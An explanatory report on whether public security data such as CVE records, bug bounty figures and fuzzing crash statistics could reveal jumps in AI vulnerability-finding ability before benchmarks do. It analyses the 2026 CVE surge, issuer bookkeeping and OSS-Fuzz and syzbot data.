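# Real-world security data as an early indicator of AI capability gains

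## What security records could reveal about AI progress

Many people look for flaws in software, including employees of software companies, academic researchers, hobbyists who hunt for rewards, and criminals. Much of this work leaves a record, such as a numbered entry in a public catalogue, a crash report, a payment to a finder or a log of an attack. These records are called security telemetry or, more plainly, field data. Since 2024, AI systems have done a growing share of the searching. Google's Big Sleep agent was already reporting unknown flaws in real code in 2024, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what language models have achieved in this work. The number of published flaws more than doubled in 2026.

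If AI systems suddenly became much better at finding security flaws, real-world security data should change, and someone watching it closely might notice the improvement before it showed up in the usual AI benchmarks. Whether this works in practice depends on how long the records take to appear and on the many other factors that raise or lower the same numbers.

### Why look outside the laboratory

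Testers usually measure AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score different models under the same conditions. In security, a task might be a capture-the-flag puzzle, where the model has to break into a small program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, or a known flaw that the model has to trigger again. CyberGym, a benchmark that comes up often in this field, consists of real flaws from the past.

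A benchmark stops measuring improvement once the best models solve nearly every task, which can happen within months. In the research group Epoch AI's catalogue of models, the page *Claude Opus 4.6* lists a score of 27% for the February 2026 model on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score on the same page is now 100%.

Scores can also mislead before they reach the benchmark's maximum. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a score comes out too high if the model saw the test questions during training, and too low if the testers fail to draw out what the model can do. Outsiders reportedly used scaffolding, which is software that wraps a model in tools and instructions, to get more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured. Security benchmarks also use prepared targets, so,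 as Lbath and colleagues point out, a good score doesn't prove that the system can do the same in real software, or show how large a part people played.

Outsiders cannot always test the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues note that leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, and in 2026 Anthropic publicly confirmed such a gap. It released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public on 5 February, then on 7 April announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, without releasing it publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company withheld the model because it judged that the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead let selected organisations use it, through a programme also called Project Glasswing, to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code.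 The programme began with eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. People without access could not test the model themselves, but they could read the security fixes that participants published.

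Defenders want warning because their work is slow. Lbath and colleagues cite a measurement in which a fix for software on company computers took more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. In its June announcement, Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. The first, GLM 5.3, came out sooner, in August, and anyone can download its weights. In Anthropic's comparison, it built working browser exploits about as often as Mythos Preview did.

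Governments face a related problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting on weak evidence may lock in rules that do not help, while waiting for strong evidence may leave the public unprotected. An indicator that strengthened the evidence a few months sooner would make the choice easier, but only if officials could trust it.

### Flaws, records and the people who issue them

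A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do something the software should not allow, such as reading another user's files or taking over the machine. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability. For example, one vulnerability that Anthropic reported in April had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it, and a script that made that connection would be an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about.

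When a vulnerability becomes public, it normally gets a record in a worldwide catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), with a unique identifier such as CVE-2020-5229. The CVE programme authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities ("issuers" here) to write the records. Issuers include software companies, open-source projects, research teams, national response centres and bug bounty firms.

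Their procedure for assigning and publishing identifiers affects any count based on them. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the issuer with the most appropriate scope, often the maker of the product, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. It can reserve the identifier before the flaw is public, and that day becomes the reservation date. Once the issuer has publicly disclosed the identifier, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. Records are late often enough that the CVE Program has a term, "Reserved but Public", for identifiers that people already cite while the record is still empty. The rules set no deadline for the much longer period between finding a flaw and disclosing it, which the CVE Program leaves to the parties involved.

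Issuers also have to decide what counts as one vulnerability. Two flaws should get separate identifiers if a programmer could fix each without fixing the other. If the issuer cannot tell, it should assign only one. If it cannot decide, after an honest effort, whether something is a vulnerability, the CVE Program asks it to lean towards assigning an identifier. The number of CVE records therefore depends partly on issuers' judgement, and could change if a few large issuers began judging differently.

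Many records carry a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with a public formula called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Under current versions of CVSS, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rates scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and those from 9.0 as critical. The older version 2 had no critical band, so long-run counts of critical flaws should account for the change.

Fuzzing and bug bounties both produce data before any CVE record exists. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it crash. Programmers relied on it long before language models could read code, and someone still has to work out whether an attacker could use a given crash. A bug bounty is a standing offer by a company or project to pay outsiders who report real vulnerabilities. The interesting figure for bounties is the acceptance rate, the share of submitted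 reports that the recipient confirms as real vulnerabilities. Two surges in reports of the same size would look quite different if the acceptance rate fell during one and rose during the other.

### From a model's ability to a monthly count

Suppose a new model can find software flaws that earlier models could not. Before that ability shows up in a statistic, someone has to get access to the model, spend effort searching code with it, and find a flaw. The finder then reports the flaw, the software's owner confirms it, a programmer fixes it, an issuer publishes a record, and someone counts the records. The statistic can change because of the model's ability or any of these later steps, but an AI indicator is supposed to measure only the ability.

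Changes in access are the easiest to see. Lbath and colleagues sort AI systems into four tiers: available only inside the organisation that built them, available to selected partners or through a sales contact, open to anyone who signs up, and downloadable by anyone. Each time a model moves to a more open tier, the number of flaws it finds will probably rise, even if the model hasn't improved. The June expansion of Project Glasswing was a change of this kind because it gave more users access to an existing model.

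The effort put into finding vulnerabilities also changes, often at the same time as AI capability. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits when it launched the programme, which made searching nearly free for participants. News can also prompt more people to search. Epoch AI, which tracks severe CVE records from 21 well-known organisations, thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the rise after the April announcement, but says greater interest in looking may also explain part of it.

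The later links can hide an improvement as well as create the false appearance of one. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and patching them. Flaws still waiting for these steps are missing from every public count. Some of the delay is deliberate. Responsible finders normally follow coordinated disclosure, which gives the software's owner a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to release a fix before the details are published.

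A made-up example shows how little a total can tell on its own. Say that defenders scan 1,000 programs a month, that the model finds one new flaw in 2% of them, and that half of the flaws reach publication within the quarter. Each month's scanning then yields

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 records.

The result doubles to 20 if the model improves and finds flaws in 4% of programs. It also doubles if defenders scan 2,000 programs with the same model, or if issuers clear their queue and publish everything on time. If the model improves to 4% but the queue grows until issuers publish only a quarter of the flaws on time, the result is 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.25, which is 10 again, and the total reveals neither change.

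Security records would reveal more about AI progress if they named the tool that found each flaw, but most don't. Lbath and colleagues found that between 2.4% and 2.8% of CVE records credited an AI system in each quarter of 2026. Because of the missing credits, that figure is a minimum rather than an estimate of AI's share.

The different kinds of field data come from different points in this chain. A crash report exists as soon as the fuzzer has run, a bounty decision is made when the flaw is confirmed, and a CVE record appears only at publication. The earlier records probably react faster but contain more errors, because fewer people have checked them. Attack data arise separately, since criminals don't report the flaws they find, and the first visible sign of a flaw may be an attack on a victim. Bengio and colleagues write that incident reports rarely show whether AI contributed to a rise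 in attacks, and that a rise can also reflect better detection.

### Leading, coincident and lagging

Economists classify indicators by when they turn relative to the business cycle. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, developed a standard way of describing business cycles in the early twentieth century, and The Conference Board, a business membership group, now publishes indexes based on that approach. A leading indicator generally turns before the economy's peaks and troughs, a coincident indicator turns with them, and a lagging indicator turns after a recession or recovery has begun.

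All three labels depend on a reference date. For the US economy, a committee of the National Bureau designates the peaks and troughs, as the encyclopedia entry *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators* explains, so an analyst can check whether a series turned first. AI has no such committee, and the event that would need a date is a capability jump, meaning a rise in what the best AI systems can do that is clearly faster than the previous trend. If the number of flaws that models find had doubled every six months for years, another doubling on schedule would be a large change but not a jump.

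Bengio and colleagues also define capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions", which include the tools and computing budget it has. A jump in capability may therefore have no single date. It could fall on the day training ended, the day a tester first noticed the jump, or the day someone built better scaffolding for a model already on sale. The same series of CVE records could lead one of these dates and lag another.

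### Earlier than which test?

"Earlier than benchmarks" can accordingly mean three things, and they differ a lot in difficulty.

"Early" could mean earlier than the developer's private tests, but public records will almost never reveal a gain that soon, because the developer has the model first. Before Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic's red team, the staff who probe its models for dangerous abilities, put the model in a closed environment with ordinary analysis tools and no special instructions. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), it found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source code, and a human validated each one. An outsider reading CVE records could not have detected the improvement sooner. Public records could come first if the developer's testers missed an ability that users later drew out, as has reportedly happened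 with scaffolding. Because the red team was searching real software, its private test results were also, in a sense, field data that only Anthropic had.

Security data could also be early in a second sense, by appearing before the developer publishes a model's benchmark scores. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its CyberGym results on 7 April, the company had spent the previous few weeks finding flaws with the model, many partners had been using it for several weeks, and some of the flaws already had fixes. An unusual cluster of fixes could have appeared in public during those weeks without explanation. But developers may publish scores within a month or two, well before a flaw kept secret for the customary 90 days is disclosed. Field data can therefore come first only where software owners fix and disclose flaws quickly, or where the developer withholds its scores for longer.

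The third meaning, earlier than wide public recognition, is by far the easiest to satisfy. According to Lbath and colleagues, by October 2025 AI agents had found, confirmed and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. That was about six months before the Mythos announcement, which Anthropic credits with starting broad conversations in the software industry and among governments. Public recognition has no exact date, so showing that security records came before it requires an observable proxy, such as the first official warning. Coming before recognition is also a weaker achievement, because published benchmarks may have preceded it too. Six months' notice would still have been useful to a hospital or ministry that reads neither benchmark tables nor vulnerability records.

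## CVE counts and the surge of 2026

Arguments about AI and software security usually start from the complete list of CVE records, which anyone can download. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 records published from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, 2.3 times as many. The rise sped up during the year. Issuers published 4,302 records in January and 16,949 in October, and the year's total had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

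Some of the 50,000 additional records describe flaws that people had known about for years, and some newly discovered flaws never became records. Judging how much of the rise comes from new discoveries therefore requires knowing what issuers do with a flaw once they hear of it.

### What issuers choose to record

The CVE Program asks an issuer to assign an identifier when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, expects the vulnerability to become public, and has agreed to cover the product. A company that finds a flaw in its own product should disclose it if the flaw could cause significant harm or requires customers to act, but disclosing lesser flaws is optional. A company that starts using an AI model to clean up old code might therefore publish hundreds of records or very few.

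The number of bugs fixed can be much higher than the number of CVE records, as Firefox shows. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, writes that an Anthropic model found 271 old bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. But Gamblin counts only 176 CVE records from Mozilla for all of January to April. Many of the 271 bugs must have shared a record or had none.

Issuers' practices can also raise the count. The Linux kernel project became an issuer in February 2024 and, as Epoch AI notes, then began assigning identifiers to thousands of bug fixes that developers had copied into older versions of the kernel. The high Linux counts of 2024 and 2025 reflect that policy, whether or not discovery sped up. Under the CVE Program, if the responsible issuer declines to act on a public flaw or doesn't answer within 72 hours, an "issuer of last resort" can write the record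 instead. When these issuers write more records, the catalogue becomes more complete and the total rises, even if nobody has found new flaws.

Daily CVE counts mostly follow issuers' working schedules. From January to April 2026, issuers published 42.8% of their records on Tuesdays and Wednesdays. One of the three busiest days was 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because 164 of that day's 485 records came from Patchstack, a company that mainly catalogues flaws in WordPress plugins.

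### Where the additional records came from

Two thirds of the increase that Lbath and colleagues measured came from six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. GitHub hosts many open-source projects and writes records at their maintainers' request. VulnCheck is a security company that writes records about other people's software. But counts rose for every type of vulnerability and at about two thirds of the largest issuers.

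CVE records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while records from third parties, such as research firms and bounty companies, rose only 1.6-fold. Vendors' records had not risen more than 1.3-fold in any year from 2019 to 2025, and third parties' records had been growing faster since 2022. Vendors already had their own source code, so better access to code can't explain why they suddenly pulled ahead. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most from AI-assisted discovery so far.

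Few CVE records credit AI with finding the vulnerability. Lbath and colleagues found AI credited in 268 records in 2025 and in 2,290 between January and October 2026, still under 3% of the total in every quarter. This is largely because many records don't name a finder at all. *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records* (Syed, 2026) examined all 4,889 records published in a two-week window and found that fewer than half named any finder, human or machine. VulnCheck gave credits in 434 of its 473 records, while GitHub gave none in 570, Microsoft none in 438 and Linux none in 416. GitHub collects finders' names and shows them on its own web pages, but leaves them out of the CVE record.

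Three of the six issuers behind most of the surge leave blank the field where an AI credit would appear. Lbath and colleagues partly get around this by also using lists of finds that AI companies and vendors publish. So far this year, 43% of records have named a finder. If all the AI-credited records were among these, AI would be credited in about 6% of them. That figure would be a minimum, because human finders don't have to mention their tools.

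The share of CVE records crediting AI barely moved during 2026, while the monthly total of records nearly quadrupled. If AI-assisted finds caused most of the growth, and finders credited AI as consistently as before, the share should have gone up. Perhaps the growth came disproportionately from issuers that don't publish credits, which would fit the prominence of Microsoft and Linux. Perhaps finders stopped mentioning AI as its use became ordinary. Causes other than AI may also have contributed a lot.

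One such cause is the number of people looking for flaws. From January to October 2026, records credited 10,326 distinct finders, up from 3,987 in 2025. The number of finders grew 2.6-fold while the number of credited records grew 2.1-fold, so the average finder was credited with fewer records than before. Newcomers received 70% of the credits, after their share had fallen to 51% in 2025. AI may well have enabled these newcomers to find flaws, but their arrival also increased the amount of searching, so the surge doesn't reflect better searching alone.

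### How much of the early growth was bookkeeping

In May 2026, Gamblin argued that the rise had little to do with new discoveries. The argument rests on a comparison of issuers in the first four months of 2025 and 2026:

| Issuer | Jan–Apr 2025 | Jan–Apr 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | +3,528 |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +811 |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | +791 |
| Linux kernel | 804 | 1,022 | +218 |
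| Chrome | 52 | 252 | +200 |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | +103 |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | −530 |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | −1,391 |

GitHub accounted for more than half of the catalogue's growth. Gamblin attributes this to a larger team and a deliberate backfill, in which GitHub gave CVE identifiers to old advisories that had carried only GitHub's own numbers. According to Gamblin, VulnCheck was numbering flaws that no other issuer had claimed. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that helps run the CVE Program, published fewer records because more software makers had become issuers themselves. This moved work from MITRE to other issuers without changing the total number of records.

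Gamblin says two issuers, GitHub and VulnCheck, explain almost all of the 6,420 records by which the CVE catalogue had exceeded a February forecast. Their additional records total 4,339, so even if all of them were bookkeeping, they would explain only about two thirds of the excess.

GitHub's figures suggest that bookkeeping explains much less than that. GitHub published 883 records in the last quarter of 2025, or about 294 a month, according to its *A year of open source vulnerability trends*. From January to April 2026 it averaged 1,078 a month, 3.7 times as many. Vulnerability reports to GitHub also rose fourfold between January and March compared with the previous 90 days, according to a 4 April post by Madison Oliver Ficorilli, a manager at GitHub, quoted in Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). The number of people reporting and the number of projects they reported on had both more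 than doubled. Backfilling old advisories would not increase the number of incoming reports or the number of people sending them.

GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) shows that private vulnerability reports rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. Requests for CVE identifiers in May were nearly ten times those of a year earlier. GitHub granted between 91% and 94% of requests throughout, so it did not issue more identifiers by lowering its standards. The backfill GitHub ran in earlier years was a separate effort to review old advisories for its own database, and it shrank from 2,093 advisories in 2024 to 367 in 2025 because few were left.

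Neither Gamblin nor GitHub divides the 4,313 records into old and newly found flaws, so nobody outside GitHub can say exactly how many were old. The close match between reports and records makes it unlikely that most were. VulnCheck's growth probably also came from a mix of the two. Garrity (2026), who works at VulnCheck, writes in *The First CVE Wave* that the company's reporting service received a flood of submissions, which were largely worthless at first and then became noticeably better.

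Gamblin expected GitHub's growth to level off once the backfill was complete, and it may have. The 570 GitHub records in Syed's two-week period, which ended no later than 26 August, correspond to about 1,200 a month, only slightly more than the average for January to April. But GitHub had been unable to keep up with its queue since mid-April, and some advisories were waiting several weeks, so the count could also have levelled off because GitHub could not process advisories any faster.

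Records from issuers other than GitHub also grew. Linux, for example, went from about 60 records a week in the first four months to 208 a week in Syed's window. The dispute over the spring matters fairly little for the year as a whole, since its 4,339 records are less than 9% of the increase up to October, though backfilling may have continued after April. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes a forecast update that listed both AI-assisted discovery and issuers clearing their backlogs as causes.

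### Two ways to clean the series

To limit this noise, Epoch AI counts only high and critical flaws published by 21 organisations whose practices seem trustworthy, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Oracle, Linux and Mozilla. It excludes VulnCheck, Patchstack and the records GitHub writes for other people's projects, but keeps those for GitHub's own products. The 21 organisations published around 1,550 such flaws in June 2026 and around 2,500 in July. Their highest monthly figure before the Mythos Preview announcement, after later revisions, was about 490.

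Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* objects to this kind of panel. The company, which models security data, complains that others have picked a set of issuers, added up their counts and declared an AI spike. If an analyst picks issuers after seeing which ones rose, the total will rise too. Empirical Security instead looked at all issuers together and then at each of the 100 largest separately. Its analysis dates from July 2026 at the latest, before most of the surge. It is also not independent of Gamblin's. The CVE Program's (2026) notes from a forum on 30 July, where Ben Edwards presented the issuer-level work, list both Edwards and Gamblin as Empirical Security staff.

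The company used what statisticians call a segmented Poisson model. Poisson models are a standard choice for counts. In this one, the logarithm of the expected monthly count follows a straight line, which means that the count itself grows by a constant percentage each month. "Segmented" means that the line may bend at some date. With μ for the expected count in month t, and τ for the date of the bend,

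log μ = a + b·t before τ, and

log μ = a + b·t + c·(t − τ) after τ.

If b is 0.015, the count grows by about 1.5% a month and doubles in just under four years. If c is 0.01, growth rises to about 2.5% a month after the bend, and the count doubles in a little over two years. The analyst fits versions with different bends and keeps the one with the best score on the Bayesian Information Criterion. The score improves with a closer fit but worsens with each additional parameter, so a bend is kept only if it improves the fit considerably.

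Across all issuers combined, in data going back to 2017, CVE counts began growing faster in October 2022, well before AI agents were reporting flaws in real software. Someone who started the chart in 2024 might credit AI with growth that was already under way. Among the 100 largest issuers, only 24 had measurably accelerated in the previous 18 months. Others held steady or declined, and a few, including VulnCheck, had been accelerating since they started publishing.

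The model can easily miss a recent change, because very few months of data follow it. It can also show changes that aren't there, because a Poisson model assumes little random variation, roughly the square root of the count. Gamblin reports an average of 1,085 records a week for early 2026. Under a Poisson model, the typical deviation from that average would be about 33, but it was actually 346, largely because issuers publish in batches. Empirical Security itself warns that constant percentage growth can't go on forever and that a monthly model fits some issuers poorly. Its example is Oracle, which later turned out to be one of the six issuers behind most of the increase.

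Later data pointed to a substantial change since 2022. According to GitHub, the whole CVE catalogue grew by 21% in 2025. At that pace, issuers would have published about 48,000 records from January to October 2026, but they published almost 42,000 more than that. The monthly count grew by an average of 16% a month over the same period. This was roughly ten times the pace of 2025, and a change in trend in October 2022 cannot explain it.

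Epoch AI's panel has better support from other analyses. In *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, Poleg built a nearly identical panel of 20 vendors from a different copy of the data and found the same steep rise, from 433 high-severity records in July 2025 to 2,363 in July 2026. Lbath and colleagues also found growth at the big vendors in the full catalogue, so it doesn't depend on the choice of panel. Four of the six main contributors they identified (Oracle, Linux, Microsoft and Google's Chrome) are on Epoch AI's list.

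Even so, Empirical Security's objection still has some merit. Its breakdown by issuer gave an early sign that the growth was concentrated, which a single total would hide. The panel also has a bias unrelated to choosing winners after the fact, because about half of its 21 organisations took part in Project Glasswing or belong to groups that did, and so had early access to Mythos Preview. Their records therefore reflect early access as well as the model's capability. Garrity's figures from May suggest that access was not the only factor. Chrome's count was up 563% on the year before and VMware's 181%, but the counts for HPE and F5, two vendors outside the group of founding partners, were also up, by 132% and 114%.

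### More severe flaws, and older ones

Lbath and colleagues found that the share of records rated high or critical rose along with the number of records, from 46% in 2025 to 56% from July to October 2026. A shift towards issuers that give high scores could cause such a rise, so they also calculated the share with the set of issuers fixed at that of 2025. That share was 38% in 2023, 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in the later months of 2026. It had been rising by four points a year before the surge, which would have brought it to 50% in 2026, so the actual figure was seven points above the trend.

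An analyst's results depend on whose severity scores they use. Poleg points out that the US National Vulnerability Database rates a roughly constant number of records each month, however many come in, so a series built on its ratings would almost completely hide the surge. Issuers' own scores avoid this problem but can be exaggerated. At the CVE Program's forum, Erick Galinkin of the chip company NVIDIA warned that AI-assisted reports can overstate severity, especially when someone asks a model for a score without making it work through the criteria. Lbath and colleagues found no sign of this in the records that credit AI, which were rated high or critical about as often as others from the same issuers. There is also no sign in these ratings that AI finds worse flaws than people do.

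Gamblin discounts the new records for a different reason. Fewer than 1% of the records expected from GitHub and VulnCheck for the rest of the year were likely to concern flaws that attackers were using or would probably use. This helps people decide what to patch first, but it has little bearing on capability, since a flaw that nobody attacks may still have been very hard to find.

A bug's age is better evidence of how hard it was to find, because an old bug in widely used code has survived years of searching. From July to October 2026, severe bugs at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Most of this increase followed the general rise in reported bugs. But old bugs' share of the bugs with a known age also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, as one would expect if finders had a method that earlier searchers lacked. This evidence is limited because researchers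 know the age of most Linux kernel bugs but only 2 to 3% of other bugs.

### The count that carries most information about AI

The total number of CVE records is the worst of these series for tracking AI capabilities. It combines new discoveries with backfilled records, CVE numbers assigned by issuers of last resort, and batches of WordPress vulnerabilities, and one issuer's policy change can shift the total by thousands.

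The best available CVE count covers high and critical flaws that vendors and projects publish about their own software, using the issuers' own scores and a list of issuers fixed before 2026. This is mainly because vendors' own records had never grown more than 1.3-fold in a year since 2019, so a 2.8-fold rise is unlikely to be ordinary variation. The 1.6-fold rise in third parties' records is weaker evidence because it followed years of fast growth. Vendors also had the code and the staff to search it before 2026, which removes two of the usual alternative explanations. Counting only high and critical flaws leaves out many small fixes that a company may or may not publish, and seems to make the surge clearer. In July 2026, high-severity records from Poleg's 20 vendors were 5.5 times as numerous as a year earlier, while the whole catalogue, at 9,919 records, was by Poleg's count only 2.5 times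 as large.

An analyst should still plot each CVE issuer against its own past, as Empirical Security does, to see whether two or three large issuers account for the whole result. Linux should have its own line because of its numbering policy, and so should the companies that had early access to restricted models.

Records that credit an AI system make a useful companion series because no other count shows the cause. Their number grew by a factor of 8.8 a year between July 2025 and September 2026, with a wide margin of error (5.3 to 14.8). Unfortunately, the two series hardly overlap for the issuers that matter most. Microsoft and Linux, whose own records contributed so much to the surge, named no finder in any of the records that Syed examined. The issuers that name finders most reliably, such as VulnCheck and VulDB, write about other people's software.

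## Fuzzing crash statistics and the flaws that fuzzing missed

Flaws that years of fuzzing failed to find are a better indicator of AI capability than fuzzing crash counts, which reveal little about AI. Crash counts do have an advantage over counts of CVE records, which depend heavily on which software people search and what they decide to publish. Continuous fuzzing depends much less on these choices, because computers test the same list of programs every day and file the reports automatically.

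### From random input to bug report

Fuzzing starts with a harness, or fuzz target, which is a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the code under test, such as a function that opens images. Someone has to write a harness for each part of the software, because a fuzzer never reaches code that no harness calls.

The fuzzer then makes inputs, usually by taking a few valid files and changing them at random. Most of these inputs are useless, so common fuzzers record which parts of the program each input runs and keep any input that reaches new code as a starting point for further changes. Over millions of attempts, this feedback gets the fuzzer past checks that purely random data would almost never pass.

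Many memory errors don't crash a program straight away, so programmers build the test version with sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. The fuzzing service discards duplicates of earlier crashes and files a report for each new one. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) describes the reports from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which give the date, the project, the type of crash and the range of code changes in which the bug appeared. Each report stays private for 90 days or until the developers fix the bug.

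Removing duplicates is hard because one mistake can cause crashes in several places. The Shape of Code (2023) describes an experiment in which eight fuzzers ran more than 15,000 times in total on a program called JasPer and found only 77 distinct mistakes. This also makes it hard to estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) explains that this method fails for fuzzing, partly because it isn't obvious when two crashes come from the same flaw.

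### What OSS-Fuzz and syzbot publish

Google runs the two large public fuzzing services. One of them, OSS-Fuzz, launched in 2016. It tests open-source software for free and covers more than 1,300 projects, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*. OSS-Fuzz publishes its build logs, daily reports of which lines of code the fuzzers ran, and bug reports once they are no longer private. Shirai and colleagues collected 72,660 of the bug reports.

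The headline totals are much cruder. An old copy of the documentation, CVEDB's *OSS-Fuzz*, gives 8,900 vulnerabilities and 28,000 bugs as of February 2023. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page gives 13,000 and 50,000 as of May 2025, an average increase of about 1,800 vulnerabilities and 9,800 bugs a year. But Google had reported just over 11,000 vulnerabilities in November 2024, so the last 2,000 would have come in six months, at more than twice the average rate. Rounding probably explains much of this apparent speedup. A copy of the page stored by the index Ecosyste.ms in May 2026 still showed the May 2025 figures, so a 2026 total requires counting the individual reports.

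The other service, syzbot, has fuzzed the Linux kernel since 2017. It emails its reports to kernel developers and lists them on a public dashboard. By December 2025 it had reported more than 13,500 bugs, according to *syzbot ci* (Nogikh, 2025), a Linux Plumbers Conference talk by one of syzbot's engineers. The conference programme put the current rate at "hundreds" of findings a quarter.

Syzbot reported 1,479 bugs from January to August 2024, up 57% from 944 in the same months of 2023, according to a 2024 conference talk by Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, *Syzbot BoF (LPC'24)*. AI probably had nothing to do with the increase, which suggests that crash counts can grow this much in a year without AI in the fuzzer. *Syzbot BoF (2025)*, the team's slides from December 2025, mentions AI only among ideas for the future, such as a trial of AI-written patches in 2026.

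### Where language models come in

Writing harnesses used to take a lot of skilled work, and Google began using language models for it in 2023. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) divides the job into five steps: draft a harness, fix the errors that stop it compiling, run it briefly to catch mistakes in the harness, run it for longer and sort the crashes, and fix the vulnerabilities. By November 2024 a model could do the first four. Sorting crashes matters because the fault is often in the harness. In one of Google's examples, the model correctly worked out that the harness had released memory too early and the software under test was fine.

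The AI-written harnesses reached more than 370,000 lines of code that fuzzing had not covered before, in 272 projects, and exposed 26 new vulnerabilities. One was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on, and had probably been there for two decades. Another was in a function of the cJSON library that a human-written harness already tested. The 26 finds, which Google called a milestone for automated vulnerability finding, were less than 2% of what OSS-Fuzz was finding in a year, too few for anyone to have noticed in the total.

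By 2026 others were doing this on a larger scale. In April the FuzzingBrain team reported generating 472 harnesses in two weeks for 58 libraries used by Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. The team filed 30 vulnerability reports, and developers had already confirmed 16 of them. It had dropped another 52 crashes after its own checks, so a raw crash count would have been 82. The team also audited 586 existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses and submitted 53 corrections. Repairing one harness exposed a minor 25-year-old flaw in OpenSSL.

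Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has passed memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects to CodeMender, a Google DeepMind AI agent that looks for the cause and writes a patch (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). For now, Google engineers review each patch before it goes out. CodeMender could considerably increase the number of bugs fixed without changing how many the fuzzers find.

Kilian and Ingram, who work at Google, still regard ordinary fuzzing as vital. It produces almost no false alarms, and most large projects can't afford to scan their code continuously with the best models. But AI systems can also find flaws by reading code, without a fuzzer, and those discoveries never enter the crash statistics. Some teams combine the two methods. Mozilla built the AI system behind its 271 Firefox fixes on its existing fuzzing setup, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery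 is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*.

### What else moves a crash count

Enrolling a hundred new projects would produce a large burst of bug reports that soon fades. Shirai and colleagues studied 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects and found that 36% of projects had a bug in their first session. The share was 20% in the second session, fell below 5% by the 26th, and then settled at around 2%.

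The burst can be big even if others have searched the code before. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* describes adding two image-processing programs to OSS-Fuzz in the winter of 2017–18. Researchers had already fuzzed and audited both widely, and one researcher thought no trivial bugs were left. OSS-Fuzz began finding security issues within hours and eventually found more than 425.

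The amount of new code also affects the number of crashes. Shirai and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhu and others, in which recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. Fuzzing therefore finds more crashes when programmers write more code, and if AI helps them do so, the count could rise because AI is producing bugs rather than finding them. Programming languages affect the count too. Shirai and Nourry (2026) found that fuzzing detects bugs more often in C++ and Rust projects, and takes longer to find them in Python.

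The number of reported bugs also depends on the rules for what to report. By 2023 syzbot had detected about 17,000 findings but had sent only about 6,000 to the kernel's mailing list, as Nogikh (2023) reported in *Syzbot*. Two years later the number of reported bugs was 13,500. At the 2024 pace of about 185 a month, two years would have added only about 4,400. Either reports rose sharply in 2025, which seems unlikely given a rate of "hundreds" a quarter, or the two totals count different things. The team has also begun fuzzing some proposed changes before developers merge them, which produced 105 findings between August and early December 2025. If developers fix those bugs before merging, the bugs never reach the kernel and the main count is lower.

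### The rising cost of the next flaw

More machine time also raises the count, but much less than one might expect. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time, but finding a few more flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines.

In one example, a company's 25,000 fuzzing machines have stopped finding anything new. The company switches to 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would then find at most five more in a month.

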